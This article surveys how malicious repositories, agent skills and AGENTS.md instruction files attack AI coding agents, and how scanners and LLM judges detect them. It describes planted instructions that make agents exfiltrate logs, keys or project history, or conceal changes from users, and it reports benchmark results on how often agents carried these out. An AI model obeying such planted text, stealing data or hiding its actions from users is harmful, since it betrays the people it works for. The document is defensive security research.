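GuardDog can scan a local folder, or it can download and scan every package in a dependency list. Scanning only the Tidewatch folder would miss the stealing dependency, because its code is in the registry. Scanning the dependency list would have a good chance of catching it. A plain npm install includes packages that a project needs only for development, but GuardDog skips them by default, according to PyPI's *GuardDog* page.

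GuardDog's code rules also skip several file types by default, including Markdown, JSON, YAML, Makefiles and Dockerfiles. This avoids false alarms in published packages, where these files mostly hold documentation and settings, but in a repository they contain much of what an agent reads and runs during setup. The rules would skip Tidewatch's AGENTS.md file, which tells the agent to upload its logs to a stranger.

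Package scanners use some evidence that a repository may lack. GuardDog checks a package's registry entry for warning signs, such as a name that resembles a popular package's, but a cloned project may have no registry entry. Learned classifiers have a different problem because they are trained on published packages. About 65% of the 140 features in SAP's classifier count file types, and those counts could be very different in a repository full of tests and build files.

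False alarms may also be more common, because tests and setup scripts often start other programs and download files for good reasons. MalGuard's false alarms were mostly test demos that did this. These scanners may miss Tidewatch's destructive clean-up, which contacts no server and reads no credentials. It therefore lacks the features they most often rely on.

Even a static scan carries some risk for the user's machine. Researchers have reported flaws in GuardDog that could have let a specially made package run code while the scanner was unpacking it. Since version 3.0, GuardDog has unpacked and scanned packages in a sandbox with no network access.

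## How scanners judge instructions written for agents

Tidewatch's log upload exists only as a sentence in AGENTS.md, so a scanner that looks for hostile code won't find it. To catch it, a tool has to judge what an agent would do after reading the sentence. Most tools that attempt this are skill scanners, which judge whether an agent skill is malicious, and their methods also apply to instruction files. Some match patterns, while others use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the material and gives a verdict. In a test of several scanners of both kinds on the same skills, the LLM judges did better, but the team that wrote the test had also developed the highest-scoring judge.

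### How a sentence becomes a payload

When a run fails, an agent following Tidewatch's AGENTS.md has to work out how to upload the logs. It finds the log files, chooses a tool already on the machine, and writes a command containing the stranger's address. A scanner could not have read that command beforehand because it was not in any file, and another agent might write it differently.

The agent also has little reason to distrust the sentence. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the programs that load skills typically pass the text to the model as a message from the user. A stranger's instructions then carry the same authority as the user's own request. *GitInject* (2026) describes a similar problem in build systems that use agents to review pull requests (proposed changes to a project). A pull request can include a configuration file, which the agent may load as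 trusted guidance for the project.

Attackers already use such files. In late October 2026, the software-security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). The same month, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's machine. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes and was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking. It led a coding agent to try to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software blocked the package because researchers had already exposed it, and staff traced the instruction to the text file only after that alert. If the package had been new, the software might not have raised an alert.

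Google found a skill that instructed agents to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside server (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026, *Beyond source code*). The skill described this as "maintenance" and advised agents not to mention it to the user. The file had been on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus engines, for nearly two months, and no engine had detected it. Code Insight, an LLM judge in the same service, did recognise the theft. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, who both work for Google, give examples of what Code Insight caught but don't report how often it misses threats or raises false alarms.

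An instruction can also make the agent write the hostile code. In an NVIDIA demonstration, a compromised dependency created an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the delay out of its summary of changes. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk such a dependency already poses, which is fair in this case because a dependency that can write files can usually do worse. But a hostile repository could contain the same instructions from the start, with no compromised dependency and no hostile code for a scanner to find.

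### Two instructions with nearly the same words

Commands are normal in an instruction file. The example on the AGENTS.md site lists commands for installing dependencies, starting a server and running tests. A scanner that flagged every file containing commands would be useless, so it has to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones that may look almost identical.

A harmless project might tell agents to upload the logs to its own issue tracker after a failed run, to help with diagnosis. Tidewatch's instruction differs only in the destination. The table shows how some simple methods would probably treat the two.

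| Method | Upload to the project's tracker | Upload to a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that matches "upload" near "logs" | Flags it | Flags it |
| Rule that also requires the name of a credential | Passes it | Passes it |
| List of known hostile addresses | Passes it | Flags it if someone has reported the address |
| LLM judge | Probably passes it | Probably flags it |

The first rule raises a false alarm and the second misses the attack. Matching more of the sentence wouldn't improve either rule, because the words they match are the same in both instructions. An LLM judge can check who receives the logs, whether the rest of the project mentions that recipient, and whether the logs are likely to contain anything private. But it still relies on information in the repository. If Tidewatch's README described the stranger's server as the project's diagnostic service, the judge would have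 little reason to flag the instruction.

A recent case has the same structure. On 5 December 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported 531 websites that all served one file, written as a skill for continuous project backups. According to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*, it tells coding agents to copy a project's whole committed history to an outside server. The file includes safety caveats, so it reads like responsible tooling. A real backup instruction would use most of the same words and differ mainly in who owns the server. Some of the best grounds for suspicion are also outside the text. Hundreds of unrelated-looking sites served identical copies, and nearly all of them did so from two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting company. A judge that read only one copy would miss both facts. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent obeyed the file.

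Pattern rules remain useful against cruder attacks. Workloft built a small scanner that checks instruction files and settings for signs such as encoded text, downloads piped straight into a command shell, and stock phrases telling a model to ignore earlier instructions. It also flags unusually large files, because the attackers JFrog reported had padded theirs to about 13 MB. The scanner caught all ten malicious test files, but Workloft wrote those files itself, so the result mainly shows that the rules matched the attacks their developers had in mind. It also flagged 3 of the company's 116 real files. Workloft acknowledges that an attack in plain English could get through.

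### SkillsMetric: scoring a skill in five stages

SkillsMetric, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, is a more elaborate scanner without an LLM judge. It reads a skill's main text file and its scripts, then adds up the results of five stages.

| Stage | What it looks for | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and constructs, using more than 50 weighted rules, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
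| Statistical anomaly | Text that is unusually random or hard to compress, compared with harmless skills | 0.20 |
| Taint analysis | Sensitive data that the code reads, transforms and sends away | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Code that does things the skill's description doesn't mention | 0.10 |

If sᵢ is the score of stage i and wᵢ its weight, the total is

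S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ + bonus

The bonus is 5 points if two stages react and 10 if three or more do, not counting the statistical stage, which often reacts to the same content as the pattern stage. The total runs from 0 to 100, and SkillsMetric flags a skill at 25 or more. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by hand after seeing how each stage behaved on harmless and malicious skills.

These numbers largely determine what SkillsMetric can detect. The weights add up to 0.9 and the largest bonus is 10, so each stage must be scored from 0 to 100. A complete path from sensitive data to the network gets the maximum score for taint analysis. This adds 30 points, and no other stage can reach the threshold of 25 alone. Tidewatch's sentence about the logs contains no code to trace, no imports and no unusual statistics. It could score at most 15 points, for its keywords, so it would pass.

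To test SkillsMetric, Chen and colleagues treated 2,000 skills from a public collection as harmless and made 266 malicious ones. They made 199 of these by inserting an attack into a real skill and wrote the other 67 separately. SkillsMetric detected 166 of the 266, or 62%. The results varied greatly by type of attack.

| Attack type | Detected | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data exfiltration (sending private data away) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
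| Steganography (hiding a payload in other content) | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Remote script | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| Changes to the user's environment | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Host destruction (deleting or damaging files) | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| Social engineering | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Attack split between modules | 1 of 3 | 33% |
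| Supply-chain attack | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The last three rates are based on two or three samples each, too few to tell us much. Even for prompt injection, detecting 5 of 12 samples is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 72%. According to Chen and colleagues, the five detected samples contained blocks of code, which set off the pattern rules. The method may therefore catch hardly any injections written purely in English.

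Eleven samples are also too few to show that SkillsMetric never detects host destruction. But its detection rate is still likely to be very low, because these attacks use ordinary functions for deleting files or changing permissions. They send nothing over the network, need no unusual libraries and contain no encoded text. A rule against every deletion command would flag many legitimate clean-up scripts. Tidewatch's destructive clean-up would very likely pass the scan.

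The low score for remote scripts probably has a similar cause. A script that downloads and runs a program doesn't need to touch private data, so taint analysis has no source to start from. The download also looks much like normal setup.

False alarms are harder to assess. At the threshold of 25, precision was 63%, which implies about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless skills, or 5%. Chen and colleagues also report 89% precision from cross-validation, which repeats the test on different portions of the data. Recall was the same in both cases, and they don't explain the difference in precision. Four fifths of the harmless skills were text without scripts, which contains little that most of the stages could flag, so a collection with more code might produce more false alarms.

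The researchers also had two language models use the malicious skills in an isolated environment with decoy credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a threat in 69% of 150 samples with hostile code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did so in 30% of comparable cases. Claude flagged 84% of the skills that ran a hidden binary program, compared with 42% for SkillsMetric. For skills that used steganography, Claude flagged 56% and SkillsMetric 93%. These differences suggest that rules and models miss different attacks. The models' figures may be generous, because any output containing words such as "malicious" or "credential" counted as flagging a threat.

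### AgentTrap: what scanners found by reading

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on a set of skills and then had agents use the same skills. The set, published in May 2026, has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Each task pairs an ordinary request, such as transcribing a recording or drafting an email, with an installed skill. In the malicious tasks, the skill also does something harmful. For example, one email skill has a template that adds a hidden recipient to every message.

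Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills that many people had downloaded from the ClawHub marketplace. The researchers built each of the other 81 by adding an attack to a popular harmless skill. They spread the attacks over 16 kinds of harm, so the set covers rare attacks as well as common ones and doesn't reflect how often each occurs.

Before running anything, Zhuang and colleagues gave the skill files to six scanners. Two came from Cisco and VirusTotal, three drew on the earlier research projects MalBench and SkillScan, and the sixth was the researchers' own LLM judge.

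| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco | Rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static | Rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, LLM | Rules and LLM judge | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan | Rules and LLM judge | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own judge | LLM judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal's zero is unsurprising because antivirus engines mostly look for known files, addresses and byte sequences, and the researchers had just written most of these attacks. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as a test of signature scanning, so it does not show how Code Insight would have performed.

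The three scanners with an LLM judge all found more malicious skills than the two that used rules alone, and they raised fewer false alarms. AgentTrap prompted its judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, to assess whether the skill's files implied unsafe behaviour if an agent used them for an ordinary task.

The result of 80 out of 91 is good evidence that a model can often infer what a skill will do without running it. Zhuang and colleagues designed the harmless tasks to resemble the malicious ones, with skills that control a browser or connect to outside services. The judge flagged only two of the harmless tasks, so it wasn't simply flagging every powerful skill.

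It is weaker evidence about how many attacks such a judge would catch in practice, because the same team wrote the attacks and the judge's prompt. The team used its expert analysis of plausible attacks both to write the prompt and to choose the attack methods, so the prompt may have roughly described what the judge would be tested on. The other scanners were not given such a description, which could account for part of the 30-skill gap between AgentTrap's judge and SkillScan.

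The attacks may also have been easier to recognise than real ones. To keep the tests safe, the researchers directed stolen data to dummy addresses and simulated servers. In one published example, the harmful request includes a label containing AgentTrap's name. Details like this could alert a model that reads the code, although they could equally make an attack look like a harmless test. No one revised the attacks after seeing which ones the judge caught, but a real attacker with access to the same judge could.

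The total doesn't show how the judge did on real malware, either. With 81 constructed attacks in the set, it could have missed all ten real malicious skills and still scored 80. A more convincing test would finalize the prompt first, then use malicious skills that someone else had written or collected.

### AgentTrap: what happened when agents used the skills

Zhuang and colleagues then gave the 91 malicious tasks to agents in a sandbox. They gave some models only a minimal set of tools, and also ran several of them in a full harness such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. They counted an attack as successful only if the run produced a specific sign of harm defined in advance, and as blocked only if the agent reached the attack and refused, warned or otherwise neutralised it. The last column of the table covers the remaining runs, in which the agent never reached the attack or the evidence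 showed neither outcome.

| Model and harness | Attack succeeded | Attack blocked | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku, minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
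| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1, minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6, minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

A low number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean an agent was careful. Attacks on Claude Haiku with minimal tools succeeded only 27 times, but another 56 runs were inconclusive. In Claude Code, Haiku got further with the tasks, and successful attacks rose to 72.

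Sonnet 4.6 blocked far more attacks than any other model. Zhuang and colleagues note that it blocked 56 in Claude Code, up from 30 with minimal tools. But successful attacks nearly doubled too. Among runs where the attack either succeeded or was blocked, it succeeded 36% of the time with minimal tools and 37% in Claude Code. Claude Code seems to have exposed Sonnet to more attacks without making it much better at resisting them.

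Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the standing instructions of an imaginary developer who wants no security warnings and approves every destructive command in advance. With these instructions, Sonnet blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, and 31 succeeded instead of 33. The drop of four blocked attacks is so small that it could easily be chance, though the researchers take it as evidence that a user's environment affects safety.

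Agents did worst with attacks that changed the system's settings, planted instructions for later sessions or tampered with connections to outside tools, which look like ordinary setup work. They more often recognised injected instructions and hidden payloads, which look out of place once a model notices them. For an agent, working with a repository is mostly setup, so an attacker has many places to put the less conspicuous attacks.

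All of these models date from May 2026 or earlier. Newer models may well block more attacks and might also make better judges.

GPT-5.4-mini provides the most useful comparison because it was tested as both a judge and an agent. It flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills as a judge, but as an agent it blocked none of the attacks with minimal tools and two in Codex CLI. The judge had a detailed prompt about attacks and no other task, whereas the agent had a request to complete and treated the harmful step as part of it. How well a model recognises attacks as a judge is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice one while working. A separate review before the agent starts can catch attacks that the agent would carry out, even if the same model does both.

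An AI reviewer also has to read the attacker's text, which can include instructions aimed at the reviewer. The AI Now Institute has shown that instructions scattered through a library's source code can make Claude Code or Codex act against a user who asked for a security review of that library.

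## Which files are scanned, when, and whether the same files run

In the AgentTrap tests, the scanners read the same files that the agents later used. Ordinary users can't be sure of this. A clean verdict on a repository is useful only if the scanner read every file that can take effect (scope), finished before any of them took effect (timing), and read the same files that later run (identity). Researchers and attackers have found ways to break each condition, often with files that a scanner could easily have read.

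### Scope: files the scanner skips

A skill scanner normally reads a skill's instructions and the scripts that those instructions tell the agent to run. Jeevan Jutla of Gecko Security showed in 2026 that this leaves out test files. As VentureBeat reported, a common installer copies almost everything in a skill's folder into the user's project, including any tests. Jest and Vitest, two programs that run JavaScript tests, search the whole project for test files, including the hidden folder that holds skills. The next time someone runs the project's tests, any hostile test file runs too, even if the agent never uses the skill, and it has access to the user's files, environment variables and login keys.

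VentureBeat found no publicly documented scanner that inspected these files, and it named tools from Snyk, Cisco and VirusTotal among those that don't. People who never installed the skill are also at risk, because teams often share skills by committing the folder to the repository, and anyone who clones the project gets the test file too. An agent trying to get a project running may well run its tests, and Zhu and colleagues measured their highest theft rate with code planted in a test file.

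A team can protect its own project by adding one line to its test settings that excludes the skills folder. That doesn't help with a stranger's repository, because the stranger writes the test settings. VentureBeat also recommends blocking any skill that contains tests, saying they have "no legitimate reason to exist" there. This seems too strong, since a skill with scripts may reasonably include tests for them. A scanner could read those tests like any other code.

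Settings files are also easy to overlook because they look like data, but many editors, agents and package managers accept settings that contain commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that used seven such files, for tools including VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code and npm. In one project, a commit labelled as a dependency update added six files. Five were launchers for the sixth, a 4.3 MB script containing an encrypted credential stealer. Depending on the tool, a launcher could start the script when someone opened the folder, began an agent session, installed dependencies or ran the tests.

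The Miasma script was too large for GitHub's code search, which doesn't index files over about 384 KB, so a search could find only the launchers. A scanner with a similar size limit would also miss the script. This may be why the attackers JFrog reported padded their AGENTS.md files. Static analysis was still possible, since SafeDep decoded the script's outer layer without running it.

Scanners that use a language model may also leave material out to save money. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 pairings of a skill with its repository, all of which two scanners had flagged. They asked a model whether each skill fitted the project around it, and only 15 pairings still looked suspicious. But the model saw at most 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the README, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files, so it would have missed a payload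 anywhere else. Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the repositories and judged them all harmless. Most of the alarms were therefore probably false, as the researchers concluded, but their method is much weaker evidence that any particular repository is safe.

### Timing: code that runs before the first request

When a user starts Claude Code or Codex in an unfamiliar folder, the agent asks whether they trust it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that answering yes can run code from the repository before the user types a request. One known route is a hook, which is a command the agent runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session. Codex makes users review a project's hooks separately, so the researchers looked for routes that needed no hook.

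The researchers got both Codex and Claude Code to run their code without a response from the model or the user's approval for a command. Codex lets a project define local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra abilities, and it started the researchers' server as soon as the project opened. Claude Code runs Git during startup to learn about the repository. It also lets a project's settings change where the system looks for programs, and the researchers' settings made it run a program from the repository instead of Git.

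In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone malicious projects and trust them in VS Code, which then ran a task from the projects' settings.

Datadog Security Labs names no fixed version for either route, and the vendors may not consider them flaws. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Anthropic declined a similar finding about Claude Code because it believes a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration. This rule is consistent, but few users are likely to have read that configuration. Under this rule, a scan also has to finish before the user answers the trust prompt.

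Some flaws have made it too late to scan a repository when the trust prompt appears. Nizry reported in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code ran commands from a project's Git settings and its Claude Code settings before showing the prompt. Anthropic had fixed both problems by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of the same general kind in seven command-line agents, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). One of Git's performance settings holds a command that Git runs when it checks which files have changed. Agents request this check in the background to learn the project's state. A hostile setting could therefore run code with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without approval. Manifold stressed that the flaw "is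 not in the model, or in anything new".

| Agent | When the command could run | Status on 1 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Main route fixed by version 2.1.196, a second route still open |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | No fix |
| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | No fix |
| Grok Build | On the first keystroke | No fix |
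| goose | When the user started a code review, before any contact with the model | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |

Cursor also had a fix by then. OpenAI disclosed the same kind of flaw in Codex that day, and version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool fixes it.

These fixes may not last. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from making this check before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the behaviour again in a version from June 2026.

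An ordinary clone does not copy the sender's Git settings, so the attack works only if the repository arrives as a complete folder, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive. Manifold advises people who receive a repository this way to inspect its Git settings before starting an agent, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

Cloning is only a partial defence. Claw Times describes a flaw in Cursor, patched in February 2026, that let an attacker hide a second set of Git data inside a cloned repository and use it to run code. An advisory in Corgea's *Claude Code* covers another flaw that let a cloned repository skip the trust prompt and run its hooks, but the attacker had to know or guess a folder that the user had already trusted. Anthropic has released a fix through automatic updates.

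Opening an agent in the folder to check for malware may run the malware before the scan starts. A separate scanner can also run it if the scanner calls Git inside the folder, because the hostile setting applies whichever program calls Git.

### Why better analysis would not close these gaps

In all these cases, the tools failed because they didn't open the right files or because the code ran first, so none of them shows a limit of static analysis. A better LLM judge would also have failed under the same conditions. The test file and the settings were on the user's disk, where a scanner could have read them. A simple rule can flag a Git setting that names a program, and Datadog Security Labs published a text search that finds many of the relevant agent and editor settings.

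Listing all the files that matter is hard, however. A program can treat almost any setting as something to run, so Datadog Security Labs warns that a blocklist of known variable names will always be incomplete. Similarly, a scanner that checks only known locations will miss new places to hide commands. Reading every file avoids this problem, but it takes more work and probably raises more false alarms.

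### Identity: hashes, pins and lockfiles

Even a complete and timely scan covers only the files as they were when the scanner read them. Tools use hashes to check that the same files run later. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the hash. Git calculates a hash, usually written as 40 characters, for every commit, which is a saved version of the project. The hash depends on all of the commit's files and on the history before it.

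Pinning tells a tool to fetch one particular commit by its hash, whereas a branch name such as "main" refers to whichever commit is currently the latest on that branch. Red Hat (2026) points out that reinstalling an unpinned Claude Code plug-in fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment. A plug-in author could therefore submit a clean version for scanning and add a hostile file after it passed.

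A lockfile does a similar job for packages. A project's dependency list may accept a range of versions, such as any release from 2.0 up to 3.0. The lockfile records the exact version of each package, including the packages that other packages need, and usually a hash of each. If it records version 2.1, a scanner can examine that version, and an agent that installs strictly from the lockfile will get the same code even if version 2.2 has come out. A project that had locked an earlier release of axios and installed this way would not have received the compromised one.

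With a cloned repository, the simplest approach is to scan the local copy and have the agent use that copy without fetching updates. But installing dependencies can add unscanned files, such as the AGENTS.md file in the NVIDIA demonstration.

A hash detects changes only in the content it covers. Codex stores a hash of each hook's definition and, if the definition changes, skips the hook until the user reviews it again. But the definition may just name a script, and the hash does not cover the script's contents. Someone could then edit the script to change what an approved hook does without triggering another review.

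### Plugin4Shell: pins that the agents did not check

Marketplaces for agent plugins pin plugins to a specific commit so that users receive the version a reviewer approved. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git but did not verify that it had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up names to deliver different code while the pin still appeared to work.

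*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a plugin already in use without any action by the user. A scan of the approved commit would still be accurate for that commit, but it would not cover the code that runs after the update.

The agent lacks a simple check that compares the hash of the commit it received with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR Security argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem because the agent does the fetching. A marketplace could block one version of the attack by accepting only plugins from hosts that forbid the misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. That would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

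Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Trent reports that Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the researchers published, and that Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it.

AIR Security sells a plugin marketplace and filter, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise other marketplaces' weaknesses. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, although its earlier work on hijacked skills seems to be a clear precedent. But two vendors changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

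### Repositories that change hands

Someone else can also gain control of a repository's address. The marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills, but their command-line tools download the files from GitHub. If a repository's owner renames their GitHub account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and publish different files at the old address. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads.

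Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, 77 listed on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, that pointed to seven repositories open to takeover. Most of the skills had few users. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), because they had to register each test account by hand. There may well be other vulnerable repositories with fewer stars.

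The researchers have kept the seven account names, so no one else can use them. They also reported the problem to the marketplaces and recommended that marketplaces distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does. This would also protect users from future takeovers. AIR Security reports much larger numbers from its earlier work, in which repository takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents.

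A pin would also protect users if the agent checks it. A new owner cannot realistically create different files with the same hash, so the installation would either fail or deliver the original files. Without a pin, the marketplace may still display a clean scan result for the previous owner's files.

### What a pin guarantees

A pin that the agent checks guarantees that the code is the same, but not that it is harmless. If a user pinned Tidewatch and locked all its packages, the dependency would still steal environment variables and the clean-up would still delete neighbouring folders. If a scanner missed either fault the first time, the same faulty code would still run.

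A hash also doesn't establish who wrote the code or whether the project's maintainers approved it. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers disguised malicious commits in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, by exploiting gaps in how people trust pinned commits. GitHub's newer lockfiles for these automated jobs don't establish where the code came from either.

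Pins also keep out security fixes, so users eventually have to update them. Each update brings in new code, which needs another scan before the agent uses it. VentureBeat recommends reviewing the changes every time, which is less work than reviewing the whole project again. However, a small change can alter the effect of existing code, for example by starting a script that nothing had used before, so the reviewer also has to read any existing code that the change affects. A pin also does not cover anything that a pinned script downloads when it runs.

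## Why complete code can still leave behaviour and purpose undecided

Even if a scanner reads every byte of a repository and its packages before anything runs, and the agent then uses exactly those files, the scanner can still fail to work out what the code will do. It can also work that out correctly but misjudge whether the user would want it done. Mathematical proofs show that no scanner can predict the behaviour of every program, but they don't rule out scanners that do well on ordinary code. In practice, misjudging purpose seems to cause more errors than mispredicting behaviour, at least with agent skills, where scanners have flagged nearly half of one marketplace.

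### Why no scanner can be right about every program

The computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to carry a copy of itself, not necessarily an exact one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) asked whether some procedure, D, could examine any program and always correctly report whether it is a virus. To show that none could, Cohen described a program, CV, that contains D and works as follows.

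1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
3. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong.

Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist. The argument also works for behaviours other than infection. If CV deleted the user's other projects instead, the same steps would rule out a perfect detector of destructive programs.

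*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives a version of this argument that doesn't require the repository to contain a copy of the user's scanner, which a real repository is unlikely to do. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P, makes it write only to temporary copies of files so that it cannot infect anything itself, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program infects something only if P stops. Anyone with a perfect virus detector could therefore find out whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's proof.

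Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about behaviour. It covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

"Contains a deletion command" doesn't meet the first condition because it concerns the program's text, and a scanner can easily check it. "Deletes files outside its own folder" meets both conditions if changes to files count as part of the program's output. An LLM judge is also a computer program, so the theorem applies to it however capable the model is.

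### What the proofs leave possible

The proofs rule out a scanner that always finishes and is never wrong, but they still allow one that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write.

A scanner can also avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. It will miss nothing if it flags every program it cannot prove safe. The static version of Packj came close to this in the npm study, where it caught nearly all the malware but also flagged most of the harmless packages. The rule-based scanner used by the marketplace ClawHub is near the opposite extreme. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that it flagged none of 591 harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

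Another option is to accept only files in a format restricted enough to analyse completely. If a settings format cannot express commands, a scanner can check that a file follows the format without having to predict its behaviour.

Cohen thought that no detector could catch every virus, but that for any particular virus there was a detector that could catch it. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) reports that Chess and White later qualified the second claim by proving that some viruses have no error-free detector, even if an analyst understands the virus completely.

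The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory and time. Evans points out that a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a scanner could in theory simulate a program until it either stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical because even a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Bueno and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether a program unpacks hidden code and then runs it. They proved that a procedure can always answer this if the program's running time has a limit. But the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. They suggest learning from hardware engineers, who have spent three decades finding ways to handle such problems in the cases that matter to them. For real programs, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation the analysis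 needs, not logical impossibility.

### Code disguised to make analysis expensive

An attacker can deliberately make code harder to analyse without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda disguised three computer worms so that important values, such as where the program stores its data, became clear only when the program ran. The worms still worked. Four commercial virus scanners recognised all three originals, but two missed every disguised version and the other two missed one each.

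The researchers also tried a more advanced detector that looked for a behaviour, a program copying its own file, rather than known byte sequences. It caught all three originals and none of the disguised versions. With one form of the disguise, recovering a hidden value exactly would require solving an NP-complete problem.

The disguise made ordinary programs more than three times as large on average and about 50% slower in demanding tests. Neither the added size nor the slowdown would deter many attackers. Flagging every program that shows signs of disguise would cause false alarms, because companies also disguise code to protect their intellectual property. Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders also need to observe programs while they run.

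This test used compiled programs and covered only three worms and the tools of 2007. Repositories consist mostly of readable source code, where a heavily disguised file stands out. In the npm study, the researchers found no evasion technique in about 80% of the known malware. Disguise therefore probably explains only a minority of the attacks that repository scanners miss, although a determined attacker can still use it.

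### Capability and intent

A careful reader can see that Tidewatch's clean-up deletes every folder next to the project, but the code doesn't show why the author wrote the clean-up or whether the user would agree to the deletion.

Capability is what code or an instruction can do with the access it has. Intent is what its author means it to do to the user. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives an example of a virus that isn't intended to harm the user. A "compression virus" spreads from program to program and shrinks each one to save disk space, but asks the user's permission first. It is a virus by definition because it can infect other programs, yet a user might be glad to have it.

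Yang and colleagues use a similar distinction to classify skills. They call a skill malicious if its author designed it to compromise the user, and risky if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour could still do damage. They call a skill suspicious if they cannot determine the intent. Most scanners give one verdict for all three.

Knowing that a command can delete files establishes little about its purpose. In *"Do Not Mention This to the User"*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged a routine command as destructive when it cleared downloaded package lists during the building of a container, an isolated package of software. Tidewatch's clean-up also deletes files, but in a different folder. A scanner that works out which folder a command affects can often tell the two apart, which improves on tools like SkillsMetric that caught none of the destructive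 skills in their test.

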